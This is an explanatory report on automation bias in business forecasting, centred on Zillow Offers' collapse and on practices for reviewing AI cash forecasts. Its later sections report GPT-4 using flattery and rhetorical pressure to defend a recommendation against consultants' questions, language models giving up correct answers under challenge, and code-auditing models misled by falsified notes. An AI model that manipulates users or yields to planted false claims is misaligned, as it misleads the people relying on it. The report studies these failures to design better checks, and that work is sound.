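Zillow's loans also limited how many homes it could keep for more than six months, so it could not simply wait for better prices. At the end of October, analysts at KeyBanc, an investment bank, found that Zillow had listed two-thirds of the homes they examined for less than it had paid. On 2 November Zillow announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its workforce. The whole company lost $528 million in 2021.

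### The model or the managers

Zillow blamed its forecasts. It told investors that it had been "unable to accurately forecast future home prices" (quoted by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, 2025) and that its pricing algorithm's errors had been far more volatile than expected. Barton wrote to employees that the business would need at least ten times its current scale to succeed, which would put billions of dollars at risk. Lambert's account mostly supports the forecasting explanation, saying that by spring the market had overheated so much that the algorithm had difficulty predicting prices.

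The investors blame the executives, alleging that Zillow overruled its model to reach its purchase targets and then told shareholders that better pricing models had produced the growth. After speaking to employees and competitors, Bloomberg Businessweek also concluded that the way Zillow used its software did more harm than the software itself.

Zillow's lawyers denied fraud but do not seem to have denied that the manual overlays existed. They argued on appeal that Zillow had not revealed the overlays until 9 and 17 November 2021, after the period covered by the lawsuit. The remaining disagreement is therefore about why Zillow added them, how much of the loss they caused and whether the company misled shareholders.

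The overlays were probably large enough to explain most of the loss. The write-down was about $30,000 a home, or roughly 8% of the $358,000 average price, and the data scientist put the average overlay at 7% to 8%. This supports the investors' explanation but does not prove it, because Zillow also had to sell quickly, homes bought later in the year may have cost more than $358,000, and the overlay figure comes from one former employee's memory.

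The pricing analyst offered more direct evidence. Managers asked him to review homes that hadn't sold after 60 or 90 days, and he always concluded that they would have sold at his price. But he reviewed only the failures, so he would not have seen homes that sold well despite an overlay. Zillow also assessed him on the accuracy of his valuations, which gave him a reason to blame the overlay.

Both explanations could be partly right. The model had been too low in early 2021, so raising its prices was reasonable. But in June, Zillow introduced a new Zestimate that reacted faster to the market. For example, if the old model valued a $400,000 home at $380,000, adding 5% would give $399,000. If the new model valued the same home at $400,000 and Zillow still added 5%, the offer would be $420,000. Zillow may have corrected the same error twice, though only its internal pricing records could confirm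 it.

### Whether anyone at Zillow showed automation bias

If Zillow's own explanation is right, the company over-relied on its forecasts. It bet billions of dollars on prices several months ahead, with a margin of 2%, and had cut back the human checks that might have caught an error. This is not clear evidence of automation bias, because the warnings employees describe were mostly about the overlays, not the model's own forecasts. Redfin's caution was evidence against buying aggressively, but how Zillow's executives interpreted it is unknown.

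If the investors are right, the main failure was close to the opposite of automation bias, because managers overrode a model they thought was too cautious and overruled their own analysts. This resembles the upward changes to sales forecasts that Fildes and Goodwin found harmful, though here the optimism came from a purchase target. A company that mistook this for automation bias might give its managers more freedom to change the model's prices, which would make the problem worse.

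The analysts do not seem to have shown automation bias under either explanation. They noticed that the prices were too high and complained, but they could not change the added value.

People further from the spreadsheet are harder to judge. Even the pricing analyst believed that the additions were the machine-learning team's forecasts of what homes would be worth in 60 to 90 days, although he could give no specific basis for this. An executive who believed the same could have thought the model had produced a price that managers had raised, and accepted it for that reason. The data scientist said he would be very surprised if Barton and the CFO had not known about the overlays, but that is his opinion, not evidence of what they knew or how they read the prices.

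### How the lawsuits ended

The investors first sued in November 2021. A federal judge let their claims proceed in December 2022 and allowed them to sue as a group in August 2024. The Ninth Circuit upheld the 2024 decision in September 2025. None of these rulings decided whether the allegations were true. In July 2026 the judge set a trial for September 2027, according to Law360's case history, *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*.

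That trial is now unlikely to happen. On 28 October 2026, about three weeks after the US Supreme Court refused to hear its appeal, Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle the case. It did not admit wrongdoing (Stempel, 2026, *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*), and insurance will cover about $48 million. A judge still had to approve the agreement, and the investors' law firm, Hagens Berman (2026), said the same day that it had not yet requested preliminary approval. If the judge approves the settlement, no court will decide between the two explanations, and the employees' accounts will remain allegations.

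Opendoor, the rival that Zillow was trying to catch, faced a similar lawsuit. Its investors alleged that it had misled them about its pricing algorithm when it went public in 2020 and when it sold more shares in 2021. Bloomberg Law's *Opendoor’s $39 Million Investor Settlement Gets Final Court Nod* (2026) reports that a judge gave final approval to the settlement in January 2026. The case shows that a company can pay heavily for how it describes a forecasting system, as well as for the system's errors. It is not evidence of automation bias among Opendoor's executives, because the dispute was about what the company told investors.

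### Forecasts that change what they predict

A published estimate of a house's price can affect what the house sells for. Fu, Jin and Liu (2022) measured this effect in *Human-Algorithm Interactions*, using snapshots of Zillow's website taken every two weeks for Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh.

A new kitchen might raise both the Zestimate and the asking price, so the researchers used changes in the Zestimate that came from comparable homes in other neighbourhoods. Zillow rarely showed these homes on the home's page, and the seller was unlikely to know about them. A 1% higher Zestimate raised the asking price by 0.66%. Once homes were on the market, a 1% higher Zestimate was associated with a 0.26% higher sale price among homes with the same asking price.

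Zillow then used the new asking price to update the Zestimate, creating a feedback loop. If a Zestimate is 10% too high, the seller asks 6.6% too much. If the Zestimate then moves all the way to that asking price, the next seller who relies on it asks 4.4% too much, and the one after that 2.9%. The error shrinks each time because sellers only partly adjust their asking prices to the Zestimate, but it takes several sales to disappear. It can also spread, because a listed home can affect the Zestimates of up to 150 other homes.

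Fu and colleagues looked for lasting effects of this kind after the US government declared a national emergency over COVID-19 in March 2020, and found none. They point out that Zillow hides a Zestimate when its likely error is too large, and that people rely less on Zestimates when the ones for nearby homes have been wrong. But this was only one shock, and buyers and sellers responded more strongly to high Zestimates than to low ones, so an upward error might last longer.

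Zillow's own purchases may have added to the loop, because each overpriced sale became evidence for the value of neighbouring homes. Lambert argues that the company probably helped bid up prices. Zillow disputes that it competed with ordinary buyers. Its effect on national prices must have been small, since the 9,680 homes it bought were about 0.6% of US purchases in a typical quarter of 2021. The effect could have been larger in the roughly 25 areas where it was buying.

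Cash forecasts also influence events, but often in a way that makes the forecasts look wrong. Suppose a model forecasts a month-end balance of 1.2 million when the company's loan requires at least 1.5 million. The treasurer calls late-paying customers and brings in an extra 0.5 million, so the month ends at 1.7 million. The model's recorded error is 0.5 / 1.7, or 29%, although its warning was correct and prevented a breach. A CFO who sees only the error may decide that the model forecasts too low and ignore the next warning.

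If a company turns an optimistic sales forecast into a target and its sales staff offer discounts to reach it, the forecast will look accurate, but the discounts will lower profits. The company may then trust the next forecast more than it should.

### Why failures of cash forecasts may stay private

Neither Zillow nor Opendoor is a case of executives deferring to a wrong AI forecast of their own company's cash. Such cases have probably happened, since so many finance groups now use AI for forecasting, but outsiders might never hear of them, for several reasons.

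KeyBanc's analysts could find Zillow's losses by comparing what it had paid for homes with its asking prices. Companies rarely publish their weekly cash forecasts, so outsiders usually can't compare them with the actual bank balance.

Most forecasting errors are also cheap to hide. A company short of 0.8 million for three months can borrow it at 8% a year for about 16,000 in interest. It might instead pay its suppliers late, or ask its bank to overlook a breach of the loan terms. Few of these remedies would attract notice outside the company.

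A large loss usually has another cause that is easier to name, such as a customer's bankruptcy, and both the software vendor and the CFO who chose the system have reasons to prefer that explanation. Even after five years of litigation over Zillow, the public record does not show how much of the loss came from the model's errors and how much from the managers' additions. A smaller company could not work this out if it never saved the model's original forecast.

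Lawsuits make internal documents and former employees' accounts public, but a shareholder lawsuit like these requires misleading public statements and a fall in the share price. Most unlisted companies have neither. Public cases therefore overrepresent large, listed companies that made optimistic bets. They also leave out most of the cost of excessive caution. When Zillow's forecasts were too low in early 2021, it missed the chance to buy homes it could have resold at a profit, but it had no write-down to announce.

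## What helps the person reading the forecast

Zillow's pricing analysts noticed that its offers were too high but could not change them. An executive reading a cash forecast can usually change the figure or her plans, but she may not notice that the forecast is wrong.

Some remedies encourage people to weigh the evidence themselves, while others help them judge how reliable the AI is, according to *Show me the evidence* (2026). Either kind helps only if it leads people to reject more bad forecasts without rejecting more good ones. Most of the evidence comes from tasks very different from corporate cash forecasting, such as planning meals, revising student proposals and auditing computer code.

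### Writing down a forecast first

An executive can write down the month-end balance she expects, and her main reasons, before she opens the dashboard. She then looks at the model's forecast and decides how far to revise her estimate. If she wrote 4.0 million and the model forecasts 5.0 million, she has a gap of 1.0 million to explain, which she might never have noticed if she had seen the model's figure first.

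This order also keeps her forecast independent of the model's. Suppose she and the model each have a typical error of 0.6 million. If their errors are unrelated, the average of the two forecasts has a typical error of 0.42 million. If seeing the model's number first raises the correlation between their errors to 0.5 without making her more accurate, the average has a typical error of 0.52 million. Few companies seem to protect this independence. *Against your better judgment* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) reports that forecasters at all four companies studied chose their changes after seeing the software's forecast.

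The best-known experiment on forcing people to think before they accept advice is by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the standard versions, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In three other versions, participants had to decide first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The results for choosing which ingredient to remove were:

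| Version | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct on all questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | Not applicable | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% | 56% |
| Forced reflection | 48% | 27% | 57% |

Forced reflection helped people resist wrong advice but barely changed their overall accuracy, which was lower than the AI's alone in every version. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the figures imply that when it was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time with an immediate suggestion and 67% with forced reflection. This difference may be due to chance, but it suggests that forced reflection also made people reject some good advice.

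The three forms of forced reflection did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first is better than waiting 30 seconds. Forced reflection mainly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work. In that half of the sample, it reduced the rate of following wrong advice from 77% to 57%. In the other half, the rate fell from 50% to 37%, which could be due to chance. Participants also found the versions with forced reflection more complex, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can make people perform worse.

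Forced reflection sometimes fails altogether. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and none of three such methods reduced the bias from AI recommendations.

People still shift towards an AI's forecast after writing down their own. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, people who had already made a forecast gave a weight of 0.65 to the forecast of an AI described as the company's, compared with 0.55 for a human expert's. The Osaka students also forecast first, and those without practice still moved about halfway towards a poor algorithm's forecast. An executive therefore needs to see her past errors and the model's next to the two forecasts. Writing down her forecast takes a few minutes a month and gives the company the first forecast it needs to calculate her shift rate.

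### Explanations that people can check

An explanation is meant to help the reader find flaws in a forecast, but it can also make a bad forecast more convincing. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes Vasconcelos and colleagues' argument that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the risk of accepting a wrong one. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 people found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than working it out alone.

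Suppose a cash forecast has a 2% chance of a serious error that would cost the company 20,000. Checking it is worth at most 400 on average. If a treasurer needs four hours at 150 an hour to rebuild the forecast, the check costs 600 and is not worth doing. But if the explanation lists the ten largest receipts with their invoice numbers and expected dates, she can compare them with the ledger in 20 minutes. That costs 50, which is worthwhile even if it catches only half of the serious errors.

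An explanation such as "receipts follow a strong seasonal pattern" is reassuring, but checking it would take nearly as long as making a new forecast. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that people tend to believe plausible explanations without examining their logic, and proposes offering supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low. Forecasting software that did this would give them to a CFO who has ignored the model since one bad month, but not to one who already copies its figures. It would have to estimate each CFO's trust, perhaps from how often they have shifted toward the model's figures in the past.

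Letting people change a forecast's assumptions may help them more than just showing them a description. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which people were better at checking and correcting an AI's data analysis when it came in steps with assumptions they could edit. In a cash model, a treasurer could change a customer's expected payment delay from 12 days to 30 and see the effect on the balance.

*Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several other displays. Showing the AI's confidence helped people follow it when it was right and rely on it less when it was wrong. People shown a chart of the AI's past performance still tended to follow it when it was wrong, so an error record may do little on its own.

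### Practice with the model's mistakes

In this kind of training, people work through old forecasts, some of them badly wrong, and then see what happened. They should learn what the model's mistakes look like and how often they occur.

The evidence for doing this with cash forecasts is indirect. Practice made the Osaka students rely less on the poor algorithm, but also less on the good one. Aschauer and colleagues cite several studies in which people lost trust faster in an algorithm than in a human adviser after seeing both make the same mistake. A training session that shows only the model's worst failures would probably teach executives to ignore it. But *Discretion in the Loop* cites work by Snyder and colleagues in which people relied on algorithms when the algorithms did better than humans on average.

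A fairer exercise would use 24 past months from the company's own records, including perhaps two in which the model made a serious mistake. For each month, the trainee would write a forecast, then see the model's forecast and the other information available at the time, and choose a final figure. The trainer would count how many of the two bad forecasts the trainee caught and how many of the 22 sound ones she left alone. If she rejects both bad forecasts and half of the sound ones, she has become more suspicious but not much better at telling bad forecasts from sound ones.

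Such an exercise takes an afternoon, and the company must have saved its old forecasts and data. The trainee may also learn to spot only the errors in the exercise. For example, a session on duplicated receipts might not prepare her for a missing tax payment.

### Someone to argue against the forecast

A company can ask one person at each review to argue that the forecast is wrong. This lets a junior employee raise doubts without seeming disloyal, even about a figure that everyone wants to believe. Doctors do something similar when they consider an alternative explanation before accepting a diagnosis.

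The case for assigning a critic in a cash review rests more on reasoning than on experiments. In the Nvidia experiment, executives became more cautious after talking to peers, but nobody in those groups was assigned to object.

A critic who has to object every month will find something to say even when the forecast is sound. Fildes and Goodwin repeat an example from the writer Nassim Taleb. On the day in December 2003 when news broke of Saddam Hussein's capture, the price of US government bonds rose and then fell half an hour later, and Bloomberg News gave the capture as the reason for both movements. If a CFO takes 0.2 million off every forecast in response to such objections, she will add a steady bias to a model that may not have had one.

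The critic should therefore have to name a fact that the model lacks, with an amount and a date. "We owe 0.3 million in tax on 15 October and it isn't in the forecast" is a useful objection, while "customers seem nervous" is not. The critic should also check whether the forecast is too high or too low, and be free to report finding no errors. The critic may help most with errors of omission, because they start by asking what is missing from the screen.

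### Reasons for changing and reasons for accepting

Many companies require a written reason for an override. The main evidence for this rule is an experiment that Goodwin published in 2000, although Aschauer and colleagues credit the finding to his later work with Fildes. Fildes and Goodwin report that having to write a reason reduced the rate of unnecessary and damaging changes from 85% to 35%. The median forecast error fell from 10.0% to 3.6%.

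The series in that experiment followed regular patterns except when a foreseeable special event disturbed them. In Goodwin (2000), *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment*, accuracy also improved when the software's forecast was the default and people had to explicitly request a change. Asking people for the size of the change, instead of a new forecast, worked less well.

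Both successful methods made it easier to accept the forecast than to change it. That helps when the software is reliable and people tend to meddle, but it can discourage a justified correction. OTexts' *Judgmental adjustments*, part of an online forecasting textbook, recommends written reasons for adjustments because they make overriding the forecast harder.

In real companies, written reasons seem to help less. In their survey of 120 forecasters, Fildes and Goodwin found almost no link between recording reasons and how much respondents thought their changes improved accuracy (a correlation of 0.09). About 69% said they recorded reasons, but at the four companies the researchers found many written in unintelligible shorthand, and nobody had sorted them into categories a forecaster could look up later. The published article, *Against Your Better Judgment*, covers 149 forecasters and still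 recommends written justification.

A fairer rule would ask for a reason whether the person accepts or rejects the forecast. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested this with 129 students at an American university. Each student wrote a short plan for a data analysis and received eight suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers had put flaws in four of them, such as invented references or an irrelevant data source. All the students had to accept or reject each suggestion, and about half also had to write a brief reason for every decision.

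| | Accepted flawed suggestions | Accepted sound suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision only | 65% | 81% |
| Decision and reason | 41% | 86% |

The study found no sign that writing reasons made students reject good advice. They accepted slightly more of the sound suggestions, though that rise could be due to chance. A company would want the same result from a cash review, but the students were editing their own writing and no money was at stake.

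Among students who did not simply accept everything, those who wrote reasons spent a median of almost five minutes deciding, compared with two minutes for the others. Many reasons for accepting flawed suggestions were shallow, such as "it's reasonable", and some just repeated the AI's argument. Students who wrote reasons still accepted two in five flawed suggestions.

Tao and colleagues did not directly compare the fairer rule with the usual one, because none of their groups explained only its rejections. But a student under the usual rule could have avoided all the writing by accepting everything, and a busy treasurer has the same temptation.

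A company can save time by asking for reasons only on large items. At two minutes each, giving reasons for 200 forecast lines would take almost seven hours, while the ten largest would take 20 minutes. A good reason includes the evidence for it, such as "accepted because the customer confirmed the payment date by phone". Senior managers should give reasons too, since 57% of the forecasters surveyed said that senior managers changed their forecasts, sometimes without consulting them.

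### Questioning a language model

An executive who doubts a chatbot's forecast will probably ask the chatbot whether it is sure. The study *GenAI as a Power Persuader* suggests that this is a poor check. According to Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, the researchers examined 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who tried to check GPT-4's recommendation of a clothing brand for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts.

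When the consultants first questioned the recommendation, GPT-4 supported it with more statistics. When they pressed further, it added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but didn't change its conclusion. After more questions, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user. A treasurer who asks why forecast receipts are so high might similarly get three more paragraphs on seasonal demand and become more confident in the forecast, even though nobody has checked the invoices.

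According to Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026), the study included 244 consultants, so the 72 who tried to check GPT-4's output were fewer than a third and may have differed from the rest. Downes, who writes about learning technology, objects that the case may not have had a correct answer and that the model dates from 2023. Newer models may respond differently. The study describes what GPT-4 wrote, but it does not establish that questioning the model made the consultants less accurate.

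Language models can also make the opposite mistake and give up a correct answer when challenged. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which they often did this, even when the user's argument was invalid. An executive therefore learns very little from asking a model "are you sure?", because it can defend a wrong forecast or abandon a right one.

The consultant study recommends checking facts outside the chat and asking for neutral, academic answers. It does not show that this works, but checking facts makes sense for cash forecasts because much of the evidence is easy to get. The treasurer can look at the bank statement, open the invoice or call the customer. These checks need not reduce justified reliance on the forecast, because a customer who confirms the payment date gives her a better reason to accept it.

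### A second AI as a checker

The same researchers suggest using other AI systems, which they call "judge agents", to criticise an AI's output. For cash forecasts this could be cheap and thorough, since software can compare every invoice with the ledger. But the second AI may accept the first one's output too readily.

*Trusting the Tool* tested this kind of deference in 16,572 audits of computer code. Language models looked for security flaws using notes from an analysis program, and the researchers had falsified some of the notes. When a note falsely stated that a safety check was present, the share of real flaws the models found fell by up to 19 percentage points. Their accuracy did not fall significantly when a note falsely stated that a check was missing, often because they looked for the check and found it.

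If AI checkers treat cash forecasts as they treated code in the experiments, a false assurance is more dangerous than a false alarm. A checker that reads "all supplier invoices loaded" may approve a forecast that is missing four weeks of payments. Telling the checker to be sceptical may not be enough, because the best instruction in the code experiments failed on new examples.

A better method was to have the model check each claim separately against the code and then tell it which claims were false. When the notes contained false assurances, this raised one model's accuracy by 12 points. A second model gained half as much, which could be due to chance. A finance team could do the same by having the checker compare the invoice count and file dates with last month's before it receives the forecast or any statement that the data is complete.

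An AI checker also misses many of the same things as the forecasting model. If nobody has recorded a late payment, two systems reading the same ledger will both predict the wrong date. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, people who saw two AI forecasts gave them weights of 0.37 and 0.28 and gave their own forecast 0.35. The two AIs together received about the same weight as the company's AI did when it was the only one shown, which is sensible if the second adds little new information.

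When a second system checks a forecast, its objections are more useful than its approval. A person can look into an objection in a few minutes, but the second system may approve a forecast because it made the same mistake as the first. Too many false objections will waste the team's time and could make them distrust a good forecast.

### One monthly cash review

A review can combine several of these practices. In an invented example, a CFO and her treasurer meet on 3 September to forecast the company's cash on 31 October. A loan requires the company to hold at least 1.5 million, and the CFO wants to spend 0.9 million on a machine in October. For forecasts about two months ahead, the model's typical error is 0.4 million and the CFO's is 0.6 million, and the two sets of errors have been unrelated.

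| Step | What they do | What they record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The treasurer checks that every data file has loaded and saves the model's forecast. | Model: 3.4 million, with the date of each file |
| 2 | The CFO writes her forecast before seeing the model's. | CFO: 2.6 million, because a large customer will pay 0.5 million in November instead of October |
| 3 | They compare the forecasts and correct the model's for facts it lacks. | Model: 2.9 million after the late payment |
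| 4 | The financial controller, acting as critic, looks for items missing from both forecasts. | Tax of 0.3 million due on 15 October. Model: 2.6 million. CFO: 2.3 million |
| 5 | They give a reason for accepting or changing each of the ten largest items, and correct the forecasts if needed. | For example, "Accepted 0.7 million: customer confirmed the date by phone" |
| 6 | They combine the two corrected forecasts. | Final forecast: 2.51 million |
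| 7 | The CFO decides about the machine. | Postponed until the company has a larger credit line |

Experiments on other tasks give some support to steps 2 and 5, while the critic in step 4 has the least support. The order of the steps matters most at the start, because the CFO cannot make an independent forecast once she has seen the 3.4 million figure. *A Planner-centric Approach to Judgmental Forecasting* (Van Hove, 2024) describes a forecast review as deciding whether to make a change, then its direction and size. In step 3, the customer's late payment determines all three.

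In step 6, the best weight on the model is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 0.69, which gives:

0.69 × 2.6 + 0.31 × 2.3 = 2.51 million

This forecast has a typical error of about 0.33 million. Buying the machine would leave 1.61 million, and if errors follow a bell curve, the chance of ending below the loan minimum would be about 37%. Under the model's original forecast, the purchase would have left 2.5 million, and the risk would have appeared to be less than 1%.

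The late customer and the missing tax explain 0.80 million of the 0.89 million difference between the model's original forecast and the final one, and the weighting explains only 0.09 million. A team with half an hour should therefore spend it looking for missing facts and take a simple average of the two forecasts.

The CFO allows for the risk of a breach in step 7, when she decides about the machine, rather than lowering the forecast to be safe. Fildes and Goodwin recommend keeping the forecast separate from the decision in this way. In step 5, the team starts with the largest items. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in long meetings change more of the early forecasts, then accept later ones with little scrutiny as they tire.

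The same steps can also lead the CFO to trust the model more than her own instinct. Suppose she had written 2.6 million only because October felt weak, and neither she nor the controller could find anything missing from the model's 3.4 million. The combined forecast would then be 3.15 million, and the chance of a breach after buying the machine would be about 1%, so she could go ahead.

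## Company controls, professional rules and law

A monthly cash review works only if the people in it pay attention. Companies can add controls that work even when people are inattentive, such as requiring a model to pass a test before anyone uses it or limiting what managers may commit based on a forecast. Banks have the most experience with such controls because their supervisors expect them. Fewer rules apply to an ordinary company that forecasts its own cash.

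### Backtests and independent validation

A model that misses by 9% on average may be excellent or useless, depending on how hard the company's cash flow is to predict. A backtest therefore needs to compare the model with a benchmark that takes almost no work to produce, such as the receipts from the same month a year earlier.

To run the test, an analyst restores the data as it stood six weeks before each of the past 24 month-ends, produces both forecasts and compares them with actual receipts. Restoring the data is the hard part, because today's ledger includes invoices that staff entered late and payments that they later corrected. A model tested on today's ledger will look more accurate than it was. A company can avoid this problem by saving a copy of the data whenever it makes a forecast.

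A short backtest can also mislead. Suppose the benchmark misses by 14% on average and the model by 9%, and the monthly gap between them has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. After 12 months, the standard error of the average gap is 12 / √12, or 3.5 points, so the model's 5-point advantage could easily be luck. After 24 months, the standard error falls to 2.4 points, and luck is unlikely to explain the same advantage.

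In an independent validation, someone who did not build the model looks for its faults. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued in April 2026 by the Federal Reserve and two other American bank supervisors, describes how banks do this. Validators examine the model's design and assumptions, compare its output with what happened, and keep monitoring it as conditions change. For a cash model, they might ask why its developers assumed that customers would keep paying 12 days late, and whether customers still do. Validation normally comes before first use, but a bank that needs a model urgently can use it earlier, with limits on its use or closer monitoring.

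The supervisors also want "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with enough expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. Zillow's pricing analysts had the expertise but lacked the standing. The Federal Reserve says the quality of a validation depends on its rigour, not on the validators' place in the organisation. A small company therefore does not need a validation department. It could borrow a controller from another subsidiary or pay an outside accountant for a few days a year.

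Most companies buy their forecasting software, and the vendor may keep its method secret. The company can still compare forecasts with outcomes if the software keeps the old forecasts, so it is worth requiring this in the contract.

### Alarms for changed data

The cheapest alarms check the data before the model runs. If a subsidiary's supplier file usually has about 400 lines and this week's has none, the software can hold back the forecast until somebody explains why. This check would have caught South's missing invoices in the first week instead of the fourth.

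Other alarms track the model's errors. The company that expects 1.0 million a week in receipts, and loses a customer who accounts for 20% of them, could set an alarm for when receipts over the last four weeks fall more than 0.25 million short of the forecasts. The shortfall is 0.2 million after the first missed payment and 0.4 million after the second, so the alarm sounds at the end of week 2, two weeks before the company breaches its loan terms. If the customer had only paid a week late, the second week's surplus would have cancelled the first week's shortfall, and the alarm would not have sounded.

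If forecast errors were ordinary and unrelated to each other, this alarm would go off falsely in about one week a year. The company needs to decide in advance who responds and whether anyone may use the forecast in the meantime, or staff will learn to dismiss the alarm.

### Limits on decisions and a named owner

A company might let its treasurer put surplus cash on overnight deposit based on the forecast alone, but require outside evidence, such as a signed contract or a customer's confirmation, for any commitment above 0.5 million or longer than three months. This rule limits the damage from a bad forecast, though it doesn't make the forecast more accurate. Zillow, by contrast, cut back its human checks as it tried to buy more homes.

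Limits also restrict a model to the purpose it was built for. A 13-week forecast built from open invoices may be very useful for deciding when to draw on a credit line but contain almost no information relevant to a five-year loan. The American supervisors warn that even a sound model becomes risky when people misapply it, and they advise further analysis before a bank uses a model for a new purpose.

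Software that moves money without waiting for a person needs built-in limits. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members suggested predefined "circuit breakers" for some higher-risk cases. In a treasury, a circuit breaker might halt all automatic transfers if the forecast balance changes by more than 0.5 million overnight.

Each forecasting model needs an owner who knows what the company has approved it for, responds to its alarms and can withdraw it from use. Without an owner, the treasurer may assume that the IT department checks the data, while the IT department assumes that the vendor does. Someone else should also assess the model's performance, particularly if the owner chose the software.

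### Forecast value added

Forecast value added measures how much each step of a forecasting process changes the error. Suppose that a company records these averages over the same periods:

| Step | MAPE | Value added by the step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark: same month last year | 14% | |
| Model's forecast | 9% | +5 points |
| Forecast after overrides | 11% | −2 points |

The model cuts error from the benchmark's 14% to 9%, and the overrides raise it to 11%. A CFO who compares only the final figure with the benchmark will conclude that the process works, and may credit the people who made the overrides.

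Banning overrides on this evidence would be a mistake. If the averages cover 100 forecasts and staff changed 40 of them, a 2-point rise in error across all 100 means an average rise of 5 points on those 40. Suppose that for 10 of the 40, staff recorded a specific fact that the model lacked, such as a letter from a customer, and that these overrides cut the error by an average of 8 points. The other 30 must then have raised it by an average of about 9.3 points. Keeping only the 10 documented overrides would reduce the overall error to 8.2%, which is lower than the error of the model alone.

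Aloysius and Hofer, who studied demand planners with McKinley and colleagues, similarly advise that people step in only when they know of a special event that isn't reflected in the system's data, such as a strike at a supplier. Aloysius also recommends that the process automatically measure and correct the biases of both the AI and its users.

If the monthly effect of overrides has a standard deviation of 6 points, a company needs about three years of monthly figures to distinguish an average loss of 2 points from chance. Including forecasts for several subsidiaries shortens this time, but a bad month tends to affect them all, which reduces the time saved. A treasurer who acts on a warning should also record the effect of her action, so that nobody counts the warning as an error if she prevented the problem.

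### What an override log leaves out

An override log records the model's forecast, the changed figure, who changed it and why. Once the actual result is known, the company can see which changes helped. If nobody changed the forecast, the log contains no alternative figure to compare it with.

A log of accepted forecasts and their outcomes doesn't show whether staff could have caught the errors. Suppose two companies each accept 80 forecasts, of which 12 turn out badly wrong. Their logs would look the same even if nobody at the first company could have foreseen any of the 12, while staff at the second had customer emails contradicting nine of them. Forecast value added doesn't show this difference either, because an accepted forecast adds exactly zero. A treasurer who approves everything unread therefore scores better than a team whose overrides added 2 points of error.

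Independent human forecasts can fill the gap. Each month, the software picks some forecasts at random. Someone with access to the usual invoices, emails and sales contacts writes a forecast for each without seeing the model's, and the software locks it. After the month closes, the company compares all the figures. Four cases might look like this, in millions:

| Model | Independent forecast | Figure used | Actual | Likely reading |
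| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.0 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 4.1 | The company had useful information and did not use it |
| 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 4.1 | Probably nobody could have known |
| 5.0 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.1 | Accepting the model's forecast was right |
| 5.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 5.1 | Someone overrode a good forecast |

The first two rows would be identical in an override log. Even with the extra column, one case is weak evidence, because the person who wrote 4.2 may have been guessing. The forecaster's notes help with this. Over many cases, the company can also estimate how accurate each source is, calculate the best weight for the model and compare it with the weight that managers actually gave. If the typical errors are the same as in the monthly cash review, the best weight is 0.69, and giving the model 0.95 instead raises the typical error from 0.33 million to 0.38 million.

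If the CFO writes the independent forecasts herself, she will probably read the model's forecasts more critically in the sampled months, and the sample will understate how much she normally relies on them. Having someone else write the independent forecasts avoids this, but the CFO may then sign a lease without seeing a warning the company already has. A sensible compromise is to keep ordinary differences between the forecasts sealed until the month closes, but to disclose immediately anything that points to a breach of a loan agreement.

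Small samples will often miss wrongly accepted forecasts. If managers wrongly accept one forecast in 20, a sample of 12 has a 54% chance of containing none of them, and a sample of 50 has an 8% chance. The method therefore suits groups with many subsidiaries or weekly forecasts.

### The ethics code for accountants

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes a code of ethics that national accountancy bodies adopt, sometimes with changes. The code lists automation bias among the biases that can distort an accountant's judgement. Accountants who intend to use a technology's output must also decide whether that output is suitable for the purpose. They have to consider whether anyone has tested the technology for that use and whether its input data is appropriate.

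The provisions on technology took effect on 15 December 2024, according to FM magazine's *IESBA issues code revisions to incorporate growing digitisation*. National dates can differ. *Technology*, a page from the Australian standard-setter APESB, gives 1 January 2025 for the Australian version.

IESBA added guidance on emerging technologies in July 2026. acts.co.za's *IESBA Issues Ethical Guidance on Emerging Technologies for Accountants* (2026) reports that the guidance covers features that make it harder to comply with the code, including giving different outputs from identical inputs and continuing to learn. Both could affect a cash forecast. If a chatbot forecasts 4.1 million on Monday and 4.6 million on Tuesday from the same ledger, an accountant cannot check Monday's figure by running the forecast again.

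The code binds accountants through their professional bodies, not companies. A CFO who belongs to such a body must follow it when she uses a cash forecast, even in a small private firm. The duty does not extend to a CFO who never qualified as an accountant, even though she may use the same software and sign the same loan agreement.

### Bank supervisors' guidance

On 17 April 2026, American supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk management (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). They expect the new version to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it.

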